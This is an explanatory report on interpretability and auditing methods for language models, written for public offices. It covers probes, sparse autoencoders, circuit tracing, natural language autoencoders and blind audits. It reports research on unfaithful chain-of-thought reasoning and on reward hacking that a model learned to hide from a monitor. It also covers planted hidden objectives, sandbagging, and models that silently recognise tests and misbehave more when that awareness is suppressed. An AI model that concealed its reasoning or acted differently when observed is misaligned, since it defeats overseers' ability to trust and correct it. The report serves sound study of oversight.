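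That result would mean little if a classifier that saw only the words of the letters did as well. The probe might also have learned a shortcut, recognising immigration paperwork, and so fail on letters about other subjects. A very flexible probe can compute the answer itself from information that the model never combined, so researchers prefer simple probes and check how well the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels.

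Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers, mostly between 2016 and 2019, found many kinds of information in activations, such as sentence length and syntactic categories, and urge caution about what this proves. A model that reads a letter may well store the birthplace in its first line, along with the date, without either affecting the draft decision.

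A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a suspect. It approximates each list of activations *h* as

*h* ≈ *c* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *c* is a constant, each *d* is a direction that the training program learns and each *a* is a strength, which is zero for most directions on any given token. The program adjusts the directions to minimise the squared error of the approximation plus *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …), a penalty that discourages it from using many directions at once. In the tiny network, a successful sparse autoencoder would recover three directions from two neurons. People or another language model then read the texts on which each direction is most active and give it a label, such as "divorce".

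A label should predict which new texts will activate the direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label may do well on one set of texts and fail when the data change. Barez and colleagues also list problems with the directions themselves. For example, some never activate, some duplicate each other, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. A direction that appears in only one of two training runs is hard to treat as a natural unit of the model's computation.

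In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that were missing from the training data. A simple probe on the activations did this better than classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's directions, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on more than 100 datasets, including in conditions where they might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

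One likely reason is that the approximation leaves something out, and a classifier given only the approximation cannot use what is missing. The comparison also favours probes, because researchers already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. An office that has both advantages should use the probe. A sparse autoencoder may still find something that nobody had thought to label. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson still call it a valuable tool.

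### Changing a value to see whether the model uses it

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output. Suppose two letters are identical except that one claimant lives alone and the other lives with a partner. The model gives the single-person rate a probability of 90 per cent for the first letter and 10 per cent for the second. In activation patching, a researcher saves the activations from the second letter, then runs the model on the first letter again, replacing its activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the probability falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the replacement has produced 60 of the 80 points of difference between the letters, or three-quarters. She can repeat this at other layers and tokens to see where the fact about the partner affects the output.

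As a control, she should patch in activations from a letter that differs in an irrelevant detail, such as the claimant's street, and confirm that the probability hardly changes. If the original patch has no effect either, the model may not use those activations, or it may get the same fact in another way, as with the either-sign fraud rule. Patching replaces everything the activations contain at that point, so the two letters must differ in only one fact for her to know which fact changed the probability.

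Patching locates a fact but doesn't show how the model combines it with others. *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to map those steps. The researchers train more readable components to imitate the model's neurons, and build a replacement model from them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million components, few of them active at once. A program calculates how much each active component strengthens or weakens the others and the final answer. The researchers then remove minor connections and group components with related meanings.

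They applied this to a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model had not simply memorised the answer. Components for Dallas activated components for Texas, which combined with components for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas components in the original model and activated those for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", the graph would have been wrong about the importance of the Texas components.

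A medical example is closer to the work of a public service. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a description of a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and had it name one further symptom to ask about. It named visual disturbances, a sign of the dangerous condition preeclampsia. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but components representing it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely question became one about poor appetite, which fits the other diagnosis on the graph, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. This is good evidence that the diagnosis affected the question. In another case, about a man with tiredness and swollen ankles, the model's question was about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

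The researchers chose these examples from their successes. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. It therefore cannot serve an office that needs an account of every decision. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and the graph shows the mismatch as a quantity that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given how the original model moves information between tokens, so it cannot explain why the model connected one word with another.

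### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds two-digit numbers. In the graph for 36 + 59, one group of components estimated the sum. Components for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activated one for a sum near 92. Another group handled the last digit. One component responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and activated another for a sum ending in 5, which together with the estimate gives 95.

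When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but there was no sign of it on the graph. The researchers traced the model's answer again within this conversation and found the same components, so the mismatch between the explanation and the graph was not due to a change in how they had asked for the sum.

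The last-digit component was active in some unexpected places, including a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The researchers also tested the component by replacing the one for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected.

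Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation and the calculation differ because the model learned them separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by developing whatever internal method helped it predict that text. The explanation is still a valid proof that the answer is 95, so a reader can use it to check the sum. But it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry typically gets 85, whereas an error in the model's rough estimate could produce a different wrong number ending in 5.

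The account may not hold for other models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that rises as it circles. They propose that the models add by combining positions on this curve, much as one adds hours on a clock face. A helix can record both a number's size and its position in a repeating cycle, so the two accounts may have something in common. But an auditor can't assume that a mechanism found in one supplier's model also operates in another's.

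### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a quicker way to read activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, a program calculates how a slight change in the activations *h* would alter those in the last layer, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

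*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(this layer).

Multiplying an activation by *J* approximates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's final step converts the result into a score for every token, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones. Averaging matters because a calculation on a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to use a word with effects specific to that prompt.

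The lens showed "spider" for a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the answer, and that the swap didn't work simply because the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8".

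A comparison with probes supports this. For 90 similar prompts, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for the unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part they could build from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped it from affecting the lens directions. Most of what a probe could detect about the concept therefore had little effect on the answer by itself.

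Their clearest demonstration of the gap between presence and use involves short passages in languages such as Spanish. They gave the model different tasks about each passage and swapped the lens direction for its language with that of another, such as French. In a separate experiment, the model had to continue text at a fixed line width, and they tried to change its count of the characters in a line:

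| Task | Does the lens show the information? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | yes | yes, "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | yes | yes, García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | yes | no, the model goes on in Spanish |
| Break lines at the right width | no, the count is absent | no, the lines keep their width |
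| State the width of a line | yes | yes, 46 becomes 65 |

When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but changing it made almost no difference. When the model broke lines at the right width, it must have used some record of line length, but the lens did not show one. So if an official saw "foreign" in a readout while the model drafted a benefit decision, she could not conclude that the claimant's origin had affected the draft, nor could she rule it out if the word was missing.

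Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions work like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The evidence that many parts of the model can use the same information is mixed. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it cannot show how those concepts relate to each other. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its readouts or predict which tasks will depend on the directions it finds.

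Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. They argue that this preference explains the earlier results, but take no position on the workspace. If they are right, the swaps can be evidence that the model uses these concepts even if the comparison with the brain is wrong.

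### Descriptions in ordinary English

A list of words still needs interpretation, and so do the graphs and labelled directions of the older tools, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of ordinary text, then reward the first for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

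The descriptions have provided useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. The faulty data were much stronger evidence than the descriptions.

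The researchers also intervened in the model by editing a description. While the model was planning a rhyme that ended in "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of its activations, along with related words. They calculated how this edit would alter the activation rebuilt from the description, then made the same change in the model. The intervention worked about half the time, sometimes with odd results. This shows that a description can contain information the model uses, but not that every sentence in it is true.

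Nothing in the training requires the sentences to be true, provided they help the second copy rebuild the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version of the experiment, the starting descriptions came from Claude's honest guesses about each text. In another, Claude deliberately wrote false ones. Claude later judged whether the trained descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text that the model had read:

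| Starting descriptions | Activation variance explained, before and after reward training | Plausible claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 61%, then 70% | 21%, then 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33%, then 68% | 0.08%, then 0.7% |

After the false start, descriptions that were almost entirely wrong produced almost equally good reconstructions. These descriptions still usually quoted the last token correctly, which may explain most of the reconstruction quality. Anthropic's tool for the much larger Opus 4.6 does better. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports Anthropic's figures, in which 64 per cent of the tool's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and put more trust in claims that recur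 across neighbouring tokens.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the tool could distinguish a true description from a rival that contained one false claim. The judge was the copy that rebuilds activations. It picked the right description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against rivals with one false claim, it succeeded only 60.2 per cent of the time, about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With only 35 cases, the tool may have been unable to tell them apart. The test covered one trained tool and only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. Claims about a model's intentions are harder to check.

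Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trace part of the problem to the use of a single reconstructed activation. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 or 1 equally often, and another fits activations that are usually 0 but are −2 or 2 one time in eight each. For both descriptions, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they earn the same reward despite meaning different things. The researchers instead score a description by how well it predicts the whole range of possible activations. On three families of open models, this limited the growth of false claims while keeping the descriptions informative.

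### Do the tools help anyone predict a model?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict how it will respond to an altered prompt. They searched many real conversations for odd behaviour and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min" but didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

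The researchers then gave another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversations and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if the shift was 15 points or less. Opus made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with access to a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions, whether Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them.

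The tools did affect individual predictions, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. Their output usually included both the feature that an edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included a cause for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where an edit did change the behaviour. In the experiment, the tools could read activations but not change them, so the results aren't evidence against patching or circuit tracing. The results also leave open whether the tools help an auditor look for a deliberately planted behaviour.

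Results like these have led some laboratories to set more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set aside the aim of a near-complete account of how a model works. They proposed choosing specific safety problems, measuring progress on a related task and using whichever method does best, including methods that don't look inside the model. Barez and colleagues list this as one of six approaches, alongside one that still aims for complete understanding. The pragmatic approach is more useful to a public buyer, because a supplier can show how often a probe detects a known problem and how often it raises a false alarm.

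### The reasons a chatbot gives

An official using a chatbot has none of these tools and sees only the text on her screen. The chatbot may give reasons after its answer, as Claude did for 36 + 59, or write a chain of thought before it. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. But it may leave out other things that affected the answer, and some suppliers show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

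Researchers check for such omissions by adding a hint to the model's input. Suppose an office has a model decide 100 claims, then decide them again with a note in each file from a colleague saying which decision he expects. With the note, 40 decisions change to match his expectation. If the reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. In the other 30, the reasoning omits what changed the decision. Answers can also vary by chance, so careful testers run each version several times.

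Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using the older models GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Each biased prompt hinted at an answer, either because the user suggested one or because the correct option in every worked example was (A). When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models often wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations supporting such answers, and only one mentioned the hint. On another task, the models justified answers that matched social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotype.

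In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with models that write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that the models could exploit to earn a reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

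These figures cover only cases where a hint changed the answer, so they don't show how often ordinary reasoning is misleading. A model can copy a hint without any reasoning, but it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues therefore argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, but they warn that this opportunity may not last. One reason for the warning came from earlier experiments at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning and often went on cheating.

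In work from 2026 that went beyond planted hints, Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to models that write chains of thought. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the visible reasoning, including cases where the reasoning was unfaithful. They also cite work by Hase and Potts on training models to give more faithful explanations, in which one method improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions. A supplier's good score on a hint test is therefore weak evidence that its chatbot will give faithful reasons for benefit decisions.

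Gurnee and colleagues found that a model also defended choices it had not made. They took questions on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and started its reply with the option it did not prefer. In 88 per cent of cases, the model then argued for that option. The J-lens often showed the word "BUT" immediately after that option, yet the reply gave no sign of an objection. In the same way, an official who types her conclusion into a draft and asks a chatbot to complete it may get a fluent justification.

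Developers' checks also suggest that written reasoning can be incomplete. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. They also found signs of unwritten reasoning about how graders would score the model in training transcripts from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the experiments on test awareness show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They don't prove that the autoencoders' English description of it is correct.

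These tools are not yet a dependable check on stated reasons. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions could identify when a hint had misled a model or when the model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training made some results worse. Lindsey and colleagues think it may not be acceptable for doctors to rely on a chain of thought, since it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

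An official can still use the stated reasons. If the chatbot writes that a claimant's savings exceed the limit, she can check the savings in the file and the limit in the regulations, and both may support the decision whatever happened inside the model. To find out whether something else affected the draft, the office has to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at about one to two dollars, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper AI investigator. In one case, they found that a model had invented a file name because it was instructed to respond with no other text. Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An office could look for similar faults in its standing instructions by removing them one at a time and rerunning a sample of old letters, which requires only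 black-box access.

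## Blind audits: does seeing inside help an investigator?

An office that reruns old letters without one of its standing instructions already suspects that instruction, but an outside auditor usually starts without knowing what might be wrong. Whoever hires her must decide in advance how much of the system she may see, and people who study and carry out audits disagree about how much access she needs. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by planting faults in language models and asking investigators to look for them without saying what the faults are.

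### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot do a rigorous job. Their argument concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which accept almost any text and whose developers had mostly given outside auditors only black-box access. The worst failures of such a model may come from inputs that nobody would think to write. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a failure, and so find prompts that look like gibberish to a person. She can also train the model a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of this, which helps her find out whether an ability is gone or only hidden.

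They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A poor audit may then do harm by giving the public and regulators unwarranted confidence in the system. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and took part in the work, adds that it is better to know a model does the right thing for the right reason than merely to observe that it does the right thing.

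Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. By querying the model, an auditor can show only that it did not pander in the conversations she tried. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal. In practice, a classifier usually could tell, because a model that follows the conversation will normally record what the user said about herself, whether or not this affects its answers.

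Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to rely on hunches about which inputs to try. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so she sees how the system treated actual people. She agrees that queries don't show which part of a system is at fault, but thinks finding the fault is a job for engineers. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, such as a healthcare algorithm treating black patients badly. She thinks an auditor who was also paid to fix the problem would have a conflict of interest. O'Neil doesn't care what a system's reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

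Her argument fits systems that have already made many decisions about known people. For a fraud score, past files can show that honest young claimants face twice the risk of a wrongful flag, without anyone looking inside the model. But past files don't help with a chatbot that an office has not yet introduced. An audit of past files would also have found no problem with the late-filing rule until the deadline moved, and would have caught the problem only after the rule had flagged 250 more innocent people. The pneumonia model would have kept passing such audits for as long as hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care.

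The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. O'Neil uses data that companies hand over or regulators insist on, which a member of the public who can only query the system doesn't have. Casper and colleagues would count much of this data as outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum and leaving open when an auditor needs more. That depends partly on whether investigators with more access find more faults.

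### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers, even by exploiting that program's faults, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

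This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the successful teams also had the training data. That data included documents describing the grader's faults, so a team could find important clues by searching text, without examining the model's activations. A supplier could provide the same documents without releasing the model. Only one team had black-box access, so its failure could also have been due to less skill or worse luck.

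Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later partly separated the two advantages. They had AI investigators examine the same model and gave some of them natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. These investigators found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than those with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. Access to internals can therefore help on its own, at least with this model. However, the tool's developers ran the test themselves, and other researchers had planted the model's aim.

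Success with one kind of hidden behaviour does not guarantee success with others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a blind test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator and many more models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released model. One version agreed with users even when the users were wrong, another invented citations about AI safety, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

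The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. When the models were asked about the behaviour, their replies revealed it too readily, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to reveal it. The milder method trained them to copy evasive replies, and the stronger one also penalised replies that admitted the behaviour. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods, the researchers produced 56 models.

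The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its general instructions, and in most conditions it had one further tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Does it use the model's internals? | Investigations that succeeded |
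|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many varied texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| The same, but the model writes what a user might say | no | 53.2% |
| The same, but each text is the start of the model's own reply | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | no | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | yes | 22.3% |

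The three best tools were all black-box. Much of their advantage came from how they were organised, because the same techniques did no better than chat alone when the investigator had to write the texts itself. In two-thirds of the investigations where the investigator could have the model continue a plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

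The results for white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average effect of adding one of the five white-box tools to ordinary chat:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | copying evasive replies | up 6.7 points |
| Documents | penalties for confessing as well | down 3.5 points |
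| Conversations | copying evasive replies | less than 1 point |
| Conversations | penalties for confessing as well | down 3.8 points |

The tools differed widely around this average. On the easiest models (first row), the tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate by 11 points, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 points on average. With the honesty tool, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these. Changing activations in the direction that had previously produced confessions worked much better, as did activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

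On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and penalties, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A supplier that wanted to hide something would presumably choose the training that makes it hardest to find. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models most resembles a future system with a real fault, and they advise against trusting a tool that has worked on only one kind of model.

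Two cases show why the tools differed. In the first, some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools did better, succeeding 15 times each. In the second case, the model gave only positive feedback to anyone from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped, but when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 on another.

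The investigator sometimes had relevant evidence but still missed the behavior. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder gave a relevant clue, the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger investigator might have made the connection, so some white-box tools may do better as AI investigators improve.

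The experiment added each tool to ordinary chat, so it does not show what an investigator would gain by adding white-box tools to the best black-box ones. Since an auditor with white-box access can use both, the results are a poor reason to refuse her access to internals. They do suggest that an office with a fixed budget should pay for well-organised queries first. The office should not treat 58 per cent as the success rate of a professional audit, because when one guess in ten is correct, someone still has to work out which one.

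### Predicting faults that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find from inside a model, because training on a narrow subject leaves traces in the activations. An investigator can look for concepts that appear there but not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret, whose activations can reveal the word if they are read just as it begins to reply. In ordinary use, though, the cause of a mistake is often in the prompt, and the investigator needs to know which of the prompt's many features caused it.

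An August 2026 study of everyday mistakes by AI models used a program called CHIVE. In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B about an animation script containing a function that produces random numbers. The function multiplies its first input by a random fraction between 0 and 1, rounds down, and adds its second input. With the inputs 10 and 2, the rounded number is from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. But the programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min", and Gemma told the user that the result would be between 2 and 9.

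Renaming the inputs to "a" and "b" left the calculation unchanged but reduced the number of answers with the mistake from 26 of 30 to 1. When the investigating AI tried other names, "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These results suggest that Gemma relied on names that implied a range instead of working through the arithmetic. They don't show which computations inside the model were responsible, but they can help predict similar mistakes elsewhere. For example, if a benefits office has a column called "end date" that actually contains the date of the next review, a language model could misinterpret it, and staff can check for this by renaming the column.

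None of the three activation-reading tools in the study helped another AI predict the effect of such edits, even after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each one. The result was the same with or without the filters that selected cases with a clear, repeatable cause.

The test excluded tools that can intervene, such as activation patching. Each correct answer was the result of changing the prompt, so a tool that could change the prompt or the activations could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The rule was reasonable, but it left out the methods that give the best evidence about causes inside a model. The failure may also be specific to activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that explaining how one feature leads to another might require the model's parameters or a map of its computations.

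The researchers also doubt the likely defence that a tool can be valuable for suggesting causes to test even if it can't settle the cause of a fault. They looked at four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of strange behaviour, including the replies in Russian to English prompts. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But the researchers already knew the answers when they obtained these guesses, and four cases are very few, so a tool may still save time by pointing investigators to the right guess. An office that pays for such a tool should find out what a capable AI would suggest without it.

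To test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, the researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the results of edits to their own prompts and to each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The experimental records were useful training material, but the models showed no sign of drawing on private information about themselves.

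Anyone who can query a model can run these edits, so black-box access is enough to find faults of this kind. Cases are harder when no one can make a clean change to the prompt, such as when an investigator wants to know whether the model behaved well in a test because it recognised the test.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for both a model's recognition that it is being tested and the change in behaviour that may follow. An auditor can sometimes see it in the model's reasoning, for instance when the model writes that a scenario looks artificial. If the model writes nothing like this, the auditor has to compare its behaviour in more and less realistic tests, or look at its activations.

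By 2025, developers had begun to look inside their models for unstated awareness. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used internal tools to do this for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, its September 2025 report on the model's safety tests. They add that system cards usually hedge their findings because nobody can check them against a known answer.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which an automated auditor held long conversations with the model. The company discarded conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then searched both the model's written responses and English descriptions of its activations for signs that it was aware of being tested. It found no signs in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent, and awareness in 7.6 per cent. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model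 did not mention it, so reading the responses alone would have missed them.

The figure depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. Only 71.3 per cent of conversations were free of unstated awareness, because one suspicious turn counts against the whole conversation. A buyer who reads that a model showed awareness in 7.6 per cent of cases should therefore ask which was counted.

For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 of its own employees' sessions with its programming assistant. About 0.3 per cent of the turns, 7 out of roughly 2,700, showed signs of unstated awareness of being tested, and none stated it. This supports the claim that the method detects something about tests. But ordinary programming differs from the tense situations in the audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs could be more common in real conversations where more is at stake. In a similar check on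 Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 programming sessions. In both, the model was discussing how to design evaluations, which doesn't show that it believed it was being evaluated.

In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the work of a public office, the model played an assistant at a credit union, and a customer wanted to add a beneficiary to her accounts. Her later remarks suggested that she might be thinking of suicide, and the model gently offered details of a crisis line. In its written reasoning, the model treated her as a person possibly in distress, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the exchange as an AI safety test. The response was good, but an auditor relying on this case would want to know whether a real customer would get the same one.

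To investigate that, researchers can suppress the suspected awareness and run the test again. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview. It took pairs of prompts, such as one in which an AI recognises a test and a similar one in which it does not, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. The researchers then weakened the model's activations along that direction. They did the same for monitoring and for AIs that behave differently when observed. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by helping users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The early version still misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

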